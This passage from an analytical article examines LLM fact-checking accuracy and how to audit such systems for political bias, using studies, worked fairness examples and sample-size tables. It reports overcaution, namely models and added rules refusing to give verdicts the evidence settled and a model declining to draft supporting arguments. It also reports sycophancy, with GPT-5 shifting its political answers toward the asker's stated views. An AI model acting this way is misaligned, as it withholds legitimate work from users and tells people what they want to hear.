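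*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) differs from the findings above in one setting, where the system searched a collection that contained the evidence. The search delivered the complete evidence for 226 of 228 claims, and 56 of the system's 62 errors happened with that evidence in hand. In another setting, the collection lacked the evidence for 37 errors, the search missed it for another 28, and only 20 errors happened with all the evidence available. Search is therefore the main problem when the evidence could be anywhere, and judgement becomes the main problem once somebody has assembled a good collection. The paper recommends recording what the search found, what the model first decided and what the system finally answered, so that a developer can tell which part to fix.

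### Claims less than a day old

Most test claims are months or years old, so the web already has plenty of material about them. *Towards Real-Time Fake News Detection under Evidence Scarcity* (2025) notes that evidence on breaking news may be scarce, unreliable or missing.

*Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026) describes RealTiCheck, a system that searches the web for news about a claim, uses an LLM to judge whether each source supports it, and combines the judgments into a verdict of "supported" or "not supported". Its macro F1 on benchmark datasets was 0.81. Macro F1 improved by 5.9% when the system used only mainstream news sources, by 14.7% when it used only relevant documents, and by 19.1% when it did both. Most of the gain therefore came from discarding pages that weren't about the claim, which is much less contentious than deciding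 which outlets count as mainstream.

The researchers then hired seven professional fact-checkers for six days to check 174 claims, all less than 24 hours old. They compared RealTiCheck with the professionals at different thresholds. A threshold is the share of the evidence that has to support a claim before the system calls it supported. If three of eight articles support a claim, for example, the system calls it supported at a threshold of 25% but not at 75%.

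With a 75% threshold, the system's precision on supported claims was 0.88, meaning the checkers usually agreed when it labelled a claim supported. With a 25% threshold, its F1 on supported claims was 0.83. F1 was 0.87 on claims where the checkers were unanimous. Arya and colleagues suggest that a newsroom could use a strict threshold on ordinary days and a looser one during major events, when missing a claim matters more. A simple majority vote among the sources often did worse than a threshold tuned to the task.

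These are good results for such recent claims, but they describe only the "supported" category. If 70% of the claims were supported, a program that called everything supported would have an F1 of 0.82 in that category. A newsroom that mainly wants to catch false claims needs to know how many the system missed. The checkers also had only the evidence available that day, so some of their verdicts may have later proved wrong.

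Chatbots have done worse on the stories that Full Fact investigates. From February 2026, its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models a neutral question about each claim just before publishing a fact-check, and again afterwards. In August, Full Fact listed 39 major errors from the first five months, some shared by several models. Grok classified an AI-generated picture of burning Jewish charity ambulances as real. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro treated a fake photograph of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as genuine. Three Gemini models and ChatGPT misdated a video of a September 2025 march to May 2026.

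Of the 39 errors, 33 came before the relevant fact-check was published and 6 came after. Several models corrected themselves by citing the new fact-check, so they had again found somebody else's verdict. In five of the six later cases, a model repeated its mistake. In the sixth, Grok corrected one error about Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but wrongly said he was not the mayor.

Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so readers can't calculate an error rate from the 39 errors. Of the 33 early errors, 27 were about images or video, which makes them a poor guide to how the same models handle a written claim about unemployment. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developer connection (an API) instead of the ordinary ChatGPT product, and had supplied links to posts instead of the image files. Google said that some of the Gemini models were out of date, and that its public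 website "consistently debunked" the same claims in a retest. But Google ran that retest after Full Fact had contacted it. By then there were fact-checks for the website to find, so the retest is weak evidence of how Gemini would have answered on the first day.

In October 2026, Full Fact published *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first results of a broader benchmark. Staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehood on the more sensitive civic questions. When chatbots erred, they typically presented out-of-date figures or policies as current, or rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Some answers also changed from day to day, so a single test may make a chatbot look more accurate than it is.

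### Grok and Perplexity on X

*@Grok Is This True?*, by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, covers 1.67 million requests for chatbots to check claims in public, the largest such record. On posts that both Grok and Perplexity had rated, their ratings matched 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the post true and the other rated it false.

The researchers also compared the bots with professional fact-checkers on 100 posts.

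| Pair | Agreement |
|---|---:|
| Grok's bot and fact-checkers | 54.5% |
| Perplexity's bot and fact-checkers | 57.7% |
| Fact-checkers with one another | 64.0% |

Both bots did significantly worse than the professionals. The agreement between the bots is harder to interpret, because people may be more likely to consult both about disputed posts, and two bots can agree by relying on the same inaccurate article.

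Versions of Grok that the researchers reached through the API agreed with fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did, and their agreement rate no longer differed significantly from the rate at which fact-checkers agreed with each other. OpenAI and Google suggested the opposite about their own products, that the public versions were better than the API versions. An API test can evidently make the public product look better or worse than it is. An auditor should test the product that the public uses, through the same interface if possible, and repeat the test after updates. The requests date from 2025, so the percentages may no longer describe either bot.

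### Languages other than English

Much of this evidence is about English, and even there matching gets worse when the dialect changes. In Magomere and colleagues' experiments, rewriting claims in Jamaican Patois lowered one model's score by 11 points, and Nigerian Pidgin lowered two others' by 8.5. In a language with few fact-checks or news sites, a system also has little to match claims against or little new evidence to find. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) points out that the standard benchmarks supply clean, complete evidence, so they wouldn't reveal the effect of having few news sites to search. Models may also misread material in other languages. In one error reported by Full Fact, Grok and a Gemini model mistook a Green Party candidate's campaign video in Bengali for an election victory celebration.

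Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, ran a more careful test in Japanese. They had LLMs answer 85 questions about misleading information on Japanese social media, then split the answers into 1,913 claims. Three people judged each claim using pages from approved sources, which excluded two fact-checking sites. Of the claims the evidence could settle, 21% were false.

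Six LLMs then judged the same claims. All six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question ("Calling an ambulance in Japan normally incurs a fee") than on background details. Only a quarter of the claims were direct answers, so an overall score mostly measures accuracy on the details and hides errors in the part that a reader cares about. The gap between the best and worst models tripled when they had to choose the right source themselves instead of reading a passage picked by the researchers. The study has no English comparison, so it doesn't show whether Japanese caused these problems, but I expect at least the wider gap between models would appear in any language.

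### Declining to give a verdict

The Japanese annotators couldn't settle 29% of the claims, although they had pages to consult for almost all of them. An automated system will encounter such claims too, so it needs a way to mark them as unresolved.

How often it should decline depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a correct verdict is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs c points, and no verdict scores 0. If the system has a probability p of being right, a verdict is worth giving when

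p − (1 − p) × c > 0, or p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong verdict does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should give a verdict only when its confidence is above 80%. If a wrong verdict does nine times as much harm, the threshold rises to 90%. The rule works only if the stated confidence is reliable, which a newsroom can test by checking whether about 80% of the verdicts given with 80% confidence are correct.

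*CLAIMGATE* (2026) checks spoken legal and medical claims only against a fixed collection of authoritative sources, and counts a wrong verdict as worse than no verdict. On 141 test claims it made 5 serious errors, compared with 20 when the same model answered without the sources. No such collection exists for most political subjects, though official statistics come close for some.

Too much caution also causes errors. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, the largest group of errors were refusals to judge claims that the evidence settled. Some came from the model, which seemed to require more explicit proof than the human annotators did. Others came from validation rules that the developers added later, which changed definite verdicts to "not enough information". On real-world claims, those rules removed more correct verdicts than they added. A developer who adds such a rule should therefore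 count the correct verdicts it blocks as well as the wrong ones.

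## Measuring error rates across political viewpoints

A system with good average accuracy can still make most of its mistakes about one party. To check for this, an auditor sorts the test claims into political groups and compares the system's errors in each. The result depends heavily on how the auditor forms the groups and which errors they count, so the same system can pass one audit and fail another.

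### Choosing the groups and the errors

The simplest method is to group claims by the speaker's party. This works for parliaments and election debates, but most people who post on social media have no declared party. The method also puts a Republican senator's attack on a Republican president in the Republican group, even though the claim helps Democrats.

Grouping by slant avoids that problem. In *Truth and Bias, Left and Right*, Clemm von Hohenberg (2023) asked a politically balanced group of raters to assume that a news item was entirely accurate, then say whether it favoured liberals, conservatives or neither. This assumption helps raters judge a claim's slant separately from its truth.

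Grouping errors by topic helps explain a gap between parties. Suppose a checker wrongly marks 20% of true claims about immigration and 5% of true claims about the economy, whoever makes them. If 70% of one party's true claims and 30% of the other's are about immigration, and the rest are about the economy, the checker will wrongly mark 15.5% of the first party's true claims and 9.5% of the second's. The first party's grievance is justified, but the developer can only fix it by improving the checker's accuracy on immigration claims.

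The auditor also has to decide whose interests to protect. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2022), in *Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems*, point out that a claim has a subject and an audience as well as a source. Marking a true claim as false mainly harms the speaker, while missing a false claim harms the people it is about and anyone who believes it. Facebook reportedly relaxed its standards for some conservative sources after complaints of bias, which helped those sources but left conservative readers more exposed to misinformation. An audit that counted only true claims marked as false would have recorded this change as an improvement.

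Most audits compare groups on one or more of four figures: the false positive rate, the share of false claims missed (100% minus recall), precision, and the flag rate (here, the share of all claims the system marks as false).

### One checker, two parties

In this invented example, two parties make 1,000 claims each. Party A makes 300 false claims and party B makes 150. For each party, an automated checker catches 80% of the false claims and marks 10% of the true ones as false.

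| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---:|---:|
| False claims | 300 | 150 |
| False claims marked | 240 | 120 |
| True claims | 700 | 850 |
| True claims marked | 70 | 85 |
| All marks | 310 | 205 |
| Share of marks that are wrong | 23% | 41% |

The checker has the same error rates for both parties, but each still has grounds to complain. Party A gets about 50% more marks than party B, while 41% of the marks against party B are wrong, compared with 23% of those against party A. These differences arise because party B made more true claims, which the checker sometimes marks as false, and fewer claims that were actually false.

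Evening out any of these figures creates a new inequality. To give party B 310 marks at the same recall, the checker would have to mark 190 of party B's true claims, a false positive rate of 22%. To equalize precision at the same recall, it could cut party B's false positive rate to 4% and leave party A's at 10%. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) confirms that equal recall and equal precision are compatible when base rates differ, but only if the false positive rates differ. The checker could instead keep both false positive rates at 10% and lower party A's precision to party B's level, but it would then catch only 99 of party A's 300 false claims (33%), compared with 80% of party B's.

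### Why the measures conflict

The best-known dispute of this kind was about COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups.

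Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be right. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and the base rate (*p*) limits the other figures:

false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

For party A this gives a false positive rate of 0.30/0.70 × 0.226/0.774 × 0.80 = 0.10, and for party B 0.15/0.85 × 0.415/0.585 × 0.80 = 0.10. If two groups have different base rates but the same precision, they can't also have both the same false positive rate and the same recall. The exception is a checker that never marks a true claim as false, which would have 100% precision for both parties even if it missed many false claims.

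Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for systems that give a probability instead of a yes or no. Applied to claims, their three conditions are:

1. Scores mean the same thing for each party. Of the claims that the system gives a 70% chance of being false, about 70% are false in both groups.
2. True claims from the two parties have the same average score.
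3. False claims from the two parties have the same average score.

A system can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the parties have equal base rates, and it can come close only if one of these is nearly true. The proof doesn't depend on how the system produces its scores, so it applies to human fact-checkers too. *The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) also shows that equal error rates guarantee unequal flag rates unless the predictor is infallible or trivial.

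The size of the conflict varies a lot in practice. If party A had made 160 false claims instead of 300, the checker's precision would have been 60% for party A and 59% for party B, a gap that hardly anyone would notice. Reducing false positives also narrows the gap. With the original base rates and a false positive rate of 1%, precision would be 97% for party A and 93% for party B.

For published verdicts, the false positive rate and recall seem the best figures to compare, because they show whether the system treats equally accurate statements alike. Chouldechova also suggests that accepting unequal precision may sometimes be the best option. Using a different threshold for each party could equalise precision, but the system could then call a sentence false when one politician says it and accept it from another. An audit should still report precision and flag rates, since party B's supporters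 are entitled to know that 41% of the flags against their party are wrong. Reporting all four figures also prevents a supplier from publishing only the most flattering one and a critic from publishing only the least flattering.

### Unequal sanctions under neutral rules

The best evidence on whether real parties have different base rates comes from American social media. In a study in *Nature*, Mosleh and colleagues sampled 9,000 Twitter users from October 2020, half of whom had posted #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the first group and 4.5% of the second, according to MIT Sloan's *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024).

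The researchers also looked at what these users had shared before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers and politically balanced groups of laypeople rated the trustworthiness of 60 news sites. By either set of ratings, the Trump group shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. According to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?*, there were 970 lay raters, and the Trump group still shared far more low-quality links when the researchers used only the Republicans' ratings. Iyer (2024) explains in *New Studies Shed Light on Misinformation, News Consumption, and Content Moderation* that politically neutral rules against misinformation would therefore be expected to lead to more suspensions of Trump supporters.

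The study shows that unequal suspension rates aren't enough to prove bias, but it doesn't show that Twitter was unbiased. The researchers acknowledge this, and Reason notes that nobody outside the company knows exactly why it suspended these accounts. Testing Twitter's fairness would require comparing how it treated users from each side who had broken the same rules.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, looked at individual posts instead of news sites. They treated a post as misleading if raters who usually disagree had found a Community Note on it helpful. Their data covered English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024.

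| | Posts by Republicans | Posts by Democrats |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of the 218,382 proposed notes | 60% | 40% |
| Proposed notes rated helpful | 10.4% | 6.8% |
| Helpful notes | 13,658 | 5,911 |

Posts by Republicans received 2.3 times as many helpful notes as posts by Democrats. The imbalance was largest on health, where Republicans wrote 82% of the posts with helpful notes, and smallest on the economy, where they wrote 64%. The researchers inferred each user's party mainly from the accounts the user followed. When their two methods disagreed or one was unavailable, they had an LLM read the user's posts. Using only one of the two methods gave a ratio of 1.7 or 2.1, so 2.3 is a rough estimate.

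Renault and colleagues considered two other explanations for the imbalance. Republicans might simply post more, but Democrats had written more of the posts in a random sample of 474,394 English posts. Democrats might also write most of the notes and target their opponents. The researchers reply that the rating system should filter out partisan notes, which would reduce the imbalance among notes rated helpful, but the imbalance was larger among those notes than among proposed ones.

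That is a good answer to the charge that the raters were biased, but only a partial answer to the charge that contributors paid more attention to one side. Raters can only judge the notes that contributors write. Suppose each party's supporters publish 100 misleading posts, and contributors write good notes on 60 of the Republican posts and 30 of the Democratic ones. Even if raters approved every note, Republicans would appear to have published twice as many misleading posts. The higher success rate of notes on Republican posts suggests a real difference, because if contributors had been nitpicking those posts, more of their notes should have been rejected. But contributors who target Republicans may also write better notes. The study is therefore decent evidence that Republicans on X posted more misleading content in this period, but weaker evidence that they posted 2.3 times as much.

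The gap also varies between countries and over time. In *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites*, Lasser, Aroyehun and colleagues (2022) used NewsGuard's ratings of news sites to assess links posted by members of three national parliaments. In the US Congress, 3.86% of Republicans' links and 0.43% of Democrats' went to untrustworthy sites. In Britain, the figures were 0.25% for Conservatives and 0.05% for Labour, and in Germany they were 0.18% for the CDU/CSU and 0.03% for the SPD. Republicans' share rose from 2.4% in 2016–18 to 5.5% in 2020–22, while Democrats' stayed at 0.4%.

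These figures are shares of links, not of false claims, but they suggest how much base rates could matter. If 3.86% of one party's claims and 0.43% of another's were false, the checker in the example would have a precision of 24% for the first party and 3% for the second. An audit from one country or election may therefore be a poor guide to precision in another, even if the system's error rates stay the same.

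### If the labels are skewed

A sceptic can object that all these comparisons depend on someone's judgement of what is false or untrustworthy. In the two-party example, suppose that 50 of the 300 party A claims labelled false are actually true, because the labellers were too harsh on that party. If the checker was trained on similar labels, it will probably repeat the mistake and mark 80% of these 50 claims, the same rate as for other claims labelled false. It then wrongly marks 70 + 40 = 110 of party A's 750 true claims, so its real false positive rate is 14.7%. An audit based on the same labels would still show 10% for both parties.

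The same labels can also make a fair checker look biased. Suppose the checker treats those 50 claims like any other true claims and marks only 10% of them.

| Party A | Recall in the audit | False positive rate in the audit | Real recall | Real false positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Checker copies the wrong labels | 80% | 10% | 80% | 14.7% |
| Checker judges the claims fairly | 68% | 10% | 80% | 10% |

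In the audit, the fair checker would appear to catch 68% of party A's false claims and 80% of party B's, so it would wrongly seem to favour party A. A developer who adjusted the checker to equalise these rates would introduce the bias that the audit was meant to find. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) warns that equal error rates on flawed labels can give a false impression of fairness.

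Chouldechova had the same worry about COMPAS, because courts know who was arrested again, not who committed another crime. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, propose calculating how many labels would have to be wrong to overturn an audit's conclusion. In the two-party example, 21 wrong labels, or 7% of the claims labelled false for party A, are enough to hide a two-point gap in false positive rates. Given how often professional fact-checkers disagree, an error of that size is quite plausible. Auditors who report this number let readers judge how far to trust the result. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) extends the approach to errors in how people choose the test cases.

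Some of the evidence from social media holds up well against this objection. The gap in Mosleh and colleagues' study remained when only Republicans rated the sites, so liberal raters probably didn't create it. An auditor can do a similar check by running the analysis once with conservative raters' labels and once with liberal raters' labels. If both versions show the same gap, the raters' politics are unlikely to be the cause.

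But the Republican raters could only judge the 60 sites on the list. The researchers had taken the 20 busiest sites from each of three categories: mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news. If the fake news category missed popular left-wing hoax sites, no panel of raters could have corrected the omission. The ratings also applied to whole sites, although an untrustworthy site can publish true stories. Community Notes avoids that problem, but only for posts that somebody chose to write about.

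### If the choice of claims is skewed

Clemm von Hohenberg showed how much the choice of items can matter by reanalysing an earlier experiment. In that experiment, people rated 24 headlines, of which half were true and half favoured each party. Clinton supporters were better than Trump supporters at telling true from false. Clemm von Hohenberg then drew 500 random sets of 16 headlines from the 24, keeping the same balance. Clinton supporters did significantly better in only 49.2% of these sets, so the original researchers could easily have found no significant difference with a slightly different choice of headlines.

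An audit that gives a chatbot a few dozen hand-picked claims has the same weakness as the experiment, which tested people. Auditors can avoid this by defining the material they want to assess, such as everything the newsroom monitored last month, and sampling from it at random. Clemm von Hohenberg's own study sampled 40 items from 775,282 articles on Google News and 40 from 710 fact-checks. Conservatives were somewhat worse at telling true from false, and liberals were somewhat more inclined to believe news that suited their side.

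Random sampling will yield few false claims if most of the material is accurate. An auditor can add claims that look doubtful, as long as the analysis gives them less weight to correct for oversampling. Without this weighting, the audit will measure precision at the wrong base rate.

### Paired tests

An auditor can test for political bias without settling whether a claim is true by showing the system the same claim twice and changing only the speaker's party. For example, the system should give the same verdict on a claim that unemployment fell by 200,000 last year whether a Democrat or a Republican made it.

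Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) provide a useful method in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, although their LLMs judged whether statements were positive or negative about immigration, not whether they were true. They took 200 statements from Austrian election manifestos, without party names or references to neighbouring sentences. They made five versions of each statement, one with no label and four that each named a different party, as in "We [Greens] stand for a modern and objective immigration policy." Each LLM was given every version in a new session, so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones, and the whole process was repeated ten times. When they compared the answers for each statement, they found that the party labels changed them.

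A version for fact-checking would work like this:

1. Choose claims whose truth doesn't depend on who is speaking. "We cut taxes" won't do, because "we" would refer to a different government.
2. Write one version for each party and one without a label. The unlabelled version shows whether the system is harsher on one party or more lenient towards another.
3. Run every version in a new session, several times, with the settings and search tools that the public product uses.
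4. Count the claims whose verdict changes with the label, and in which direction.
5. Run one version against itself. Verdicts will sometimes change by chance, and a party's effect has to be larger than that.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a check like the one in step 5, which compares two samples of the same model.

The auditor can test wording in the same way, for example by replacing "estate tax" with "death tax" or "undocumented" with "illegal". Such terms can differ slightly in meaning, so people from both sides should first confirm that the two versions make the same factual claim.

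The identity of the person asking can also distort the results. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that GPT-5's average answer to a political questionnaire moved from left of centre to right of centre when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. Because an audit may otherwise measure how the model treats auditors, the auditor should keep the asker the same within each pair, then repeat the test with askers of different politics.

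A paired test can show that a system reacts to party, but a good result doesn't show that its errors fall evenly in ordinary use. Because real parties talk about different subjects, a system that ignores party labels can still make more mistakes on the subjects one party prefers. A system can also pass by being equally wrong about everyone. The test doesn't measure which claims the system picks out for checking, and if the auditor supplies the evidence, it won't show whether a politician's name changes the search results. A model may recognise a famous quotation and ignore the false label. To measure errors in ordinary use, the auditor also needs real claims from each party and trustworthy labels.

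### How many claims an audit needs

Small audits can easily miss important gaps in error rates. In the two-party example, even an audit of 1,000 claims from each party would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points on the difference in false positive rates. The margin for the difference in recall would be about 8 points, because recall is measured only on false claims, of which there are 300 from one party and 150 from the other.

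The table shows roughly how many claims an audit needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 5% significance level. The middle columns assume that the checker has its original error rates on one party's claims and higher rates on the other's. The last column assumes that changing the party label alters the verdict on 8% of claims, in either direction.

| Gap | True claims per party, to compare false positive rates | False claims per party, to compare recall | Claims in a paired test |
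|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 points | 3,840 | 6,510 | 1,570 |
| 3 points | 1,770 | 2,940 | 700 |
| 5 points | 680 | 1,090 | 250 |

Measuring recall requires the most labelling. If 15% of a party's claims are false, finding 2,940 false ones means labelling almost 20,000 claims from that party alone. Paired tests need far fewer claims because each claim is compared with itself, and nobody has to establish whether it is true. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) recommends McNemar's test, a standard method for paired data that uses only the items where the two results differ. The paper also warns that when a small study finds a significant difference, it will tend to exaggerate it. A striking result from 50 claims is therefore suspect, whichever party it favours.

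These numbers are valid only if the claims are independent. Ten claims from one speech, or ten rewordings of one claim, provide less information than ten unrelated claims. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for related questions roughly tripled the margin of error on one reading test. An audit with claims that closely related would need about nine times as many for the same precision. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding that typical LLM evaluations report margins of error 40 to 60% too small.

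Running each claim through the model several times also helps, because it averages out chance variation in the answers. In one of Miller's examples, two runs per question reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds, so more runs can't replace more claims. Vallejo Vera and Driggers instead set the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, to zero. Miller advises against this because it changes the model's behaviour and can make the estimate less precise. Miller's advice seems right for an audit of a public product, since readers will see answers produced at the normal setting.

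An auditor who compares four kinds of error across five topics makes 20 comparisons, and one of them will probably look significant by chance. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, adjusts for this by counting every comparison, including those the auditor might prefer not to report. It also calculates how many items a test needs.

Finding no significant gap in error rates doesn't prove that a system is fair, because a test with 50 claims will rarely detect a gap even if one exists. A supplier who wants to claim political neutrality should decide in advance on the largest gap that would be too small to matter, perhaps two percentage points, and then show that the whole margin of error falls within that limit. If the measured gap is one point, give or take three, the supplier can't claim neutrality, because the true gap could be as large as four points.

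## What tests for political bias have found

LLMs usually score left of centre on political questionnaires. *PolBiX* (Jakob, Harbecke and colleagues, 2025) cites a test of 23 LLMs on 11 such questionnaires, in which most came out centre-left, and evidence that the results depend on how the questions are formatted. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) used real parliamentary votes instead of questionnaires, and found that leading models lean left or centrist and are biased against right-conservative parties. A model's political opinions are weak evidence of bias in its fact-checking, because a model with left-wing opinions may still read a table of crime figures correctly. Tests of fact-checking have looked for bias in how a system responds to a claim's wording, which evidence it relies on and how it treats the speaker.

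### Slanted words and loaded words

"Social contributions" and "mandatory contributions" can mean the same deductions from a German worker's pay, but the second makes them sound like a burden. Jakob and colleagues tested whether swapping such terms changes a model's verdict on a claim. They gathered 126 German euphemisms and loaded terms from published sources and had GPT-4o mini generate 450 more with their counterparts. They then searched for real claims that contained one word of a pair and replaced it with the other. Two annotators discarded the claims whose factual meaning had changed, leaving 930 of 3,677.

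Five annotators recorded whether each new word moved the claim left, right or neither way. They also marked judgemental words, such as "dirt slingers" for coal power plants. Six LLMs rated both versions true or false, without searching for evidence. The researchers used a regression to separate the effect of political slant from that of judgemental words, controlling for the model's rating of the original claim.

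Judgemental words mattered more than slant. They made all six models significantly more likely to call a claim false, whether the models were asked a plain question or asked to be objective. Slant had a significant effect in only three models, and not always in the same direction.

| Model | Wording the model found more believable |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | No significant difference |
| Mixtral 8x22B | No significant difference |
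| DeepSeek R1 | No significant difference |
| o4-mini | Left-leaning on social issues, right-leaning on economic ones |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Left-leaning overall with the plain prompt, right-leaning on economic issues with the objective one |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Left-leaning overall and on social issues, with the plain prompt |

With the plain prompt, the effect for Llama 3.3 was moderate. If the model had a 50% chance of calling a claim true, a left-leaning substitute would raise that to about 56% and a right-leaning one would lower it to about 44%. Asking for objectivity didn't reliably help. It reversed Llama 3.3's lean, and Llama 4 Maverick failed to give a valid answer to 92% of the prompts asking for objectivity, so the researchers left those results out.

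The comparison between slant and judgement is uncertain, partly because the annotators agreed poorly about slant (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.22). Errors in those labels would tend to hide a real effect. All five annotators were also libertarian by their own questionnaire results, and most were economically left-wing. Models may be partly justified in responding to judgemental words. The researchers treated "government" and "puppet government" as factually similar, but a model that rejects the second version may be rejecting the added accusation.

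Even so, a system that is more likely to flag claims containing loaded language will wrongly flag more true claims from a party that uses more of it, even if the system doesn't take party into account. Developers can reduce this gap between parties by removing purely judgemental words during claim extraction, but they would have to leave in words like "puppet", which contain a claim that a checker may need to examine.

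### Refusing to argue one side

Some fact-checking systems have an LLM draft a short article about a claim before they search, because the draft can make a better search query than the claim. HerO, an open system that came second in a 2024 competition, works this way. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, ran a smaller version of HerO on 500 claims from AVeriTeC. They asked Llama 3.1 8B for supporting, refuting and balanced drafts for each claim, then ran the rest of the system as usual.

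The model refused at least once on 94 claims when asked to support them, but on only 2 when asked to refute them. For example, it refused to write in favour of "5G causes COVID-19". When told to support a rumour that the Trump administration had called the singer Billie Eilish a danger to the country, it responded that it couldn't verify the rumour.

Searches based on supporting and refuting drafts had only 42% of their combined results in common, but the final verdicts hardly changed. Compared with the standard system, supporting drafts shifted 4% of claims from "refuted" to "supported", and refuting drafts changed no category's share by more than 0.8 percentage points. Bakke and Heggelund suggest that refusals bias the system against controversial claims, but the verdicts show little sign of this. Even with many refusals, supporting drafts made the system slightly more likely to rate claims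 as "supported".

The study doesn't break down the refusals by party either. Most of the claims were probably false, as the standard system rated two-thirds of them "refuted", and a model does little harm by refusing to argue for a false claim, such as that 5G causes Covid. The risk is greater when a claim is true but concerns a sensitive subject, such as crime by immigrants or vaccine side effects. If one party raises those subjects more often, the system may search less thoroughly for evidence that supports that party's claims. Developers can record refusals by party and topic, and use the claim's own words as the search query whenever the model refuses. Llama 3.1 8B is small and old, so its refusal rate is weak evidence of how often current models refuse.

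### The sources that models cite and trust

DeVerna and colleagues studied 15 chatbots and found that the search versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini tended to cite left-leaning websites with high reliability scores. They measured a site's lean by who shared it on Twitter between 2011 and 2022, on a scale from −1 (only Democrats) to +1 (only Republicans). Reliability scores came from NewsGuard, whose journalists rate news sites from 0 to 100. The most common combination was a reliability of 100 and a lean of −0.3, which are PolitiFact's scores. The pattern remained when the researchers removed PolitiFact and when they used a different list of reliability ratings. They couldn't test Gemini's sources because it rarely cited any.

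A page's lean score reflects who shares it, not how accurate it is. A page of official inflation figures gets a negative score if Democrats share it more often than Republicans do. The lean of a model's sources becomes a problem if the model overlooks accurate evidence on sites that Republicans read, or repeats a left-leaning site's choice of context. An auditor could test for this by blocking the most left-leaning sites, running the claims again and counting how many verdicts change. The auditor could also give the model the same passage twice, attributing it once to an outlet popular with Democrats and once to an equally reliable outlet popular with Republicans.

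DeVerna and colleagues say the lean could come from the models, from their search tools or from the supply of information itself, if accuracy and political lean are correlated. For the last possibility, they cite *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), in which Fulay and colleagues trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. These models, which score an LLM's answers during training, also came to favour left-leaning political statements. This might mean that the truthfulness datasets contained more facts that left-wing people like to cite, or that models learn to associate a certain style or subject with truth. Either way, developers can't assume that training a model to be more truthful will also make it politically neutral.

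Related studies have models rate whole news outlets, because a system that finds conflicting articles has to choose which to rely on. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, gave models only a site's address and asked for a credibility score from 0 to 1. The paper's 2025 revision covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, and 7,523 sites that human experts had rated. The models agreed closely with one another, with an average correlation of 0.79, but only moderately with the experts, at 0.50. They appear to share many of the same mistakes, so agreement among several models about an outlet is weaker confirmation than it seems.

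On 2,683 sites with a known American audience, all nine models showed a liberal bias by default. Telling a model that it was a Democrat or a Republican consistently shifted its ratings in favour of outlets on that side. A company that adds a political persona to its chatbot could alter which evidence the chatbot treats as credible, even without changing its fact-checking instructions.

Some of the errors were unrelated to politics. Five of the nine models misidentified aldf.com, the site of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, as that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. Smaller models made more mistakes of this kind, while larger ones more often responded that they didn't recognise a site. Models most often failed to recognise less popular sites. If a system discards sources it doesn't recognise, a party that relies on small or new outlets will lose more of its evidence.

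Models may also predict an outlet's politics better than its reliability. In *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3 70B classified outlets from their names alone. It was 87% accurate at labelling them left, centre or right, but 56% accurate at rating their factual reporting as low, mixed or high, slightly worse than always answering "high". Such a model could easily use politics as a substitute for reliability, even if nobody intended it. Mujahid and colleagues raised accuracy on reliability to 81% by asking many specific questions about each outlet and training a classifier on the answers. Their method worked better for popular and American outlets than for others.

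Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt compared three models' ratings of news outlets with expert ratings and public surveys in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*. The models matched the experts closely on 47 American and German outlets, probably in part because models also have information about outlets that survey respondents know well enough to rate. For American outlets, the models' ratings were closest to the views of people on the centre-left, but there was no consistent pattern for German outlets. The American result alone is hard to call a bias, because the experts may also be closest to the centre-left, and they may be right.

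### Changing the speaker's party

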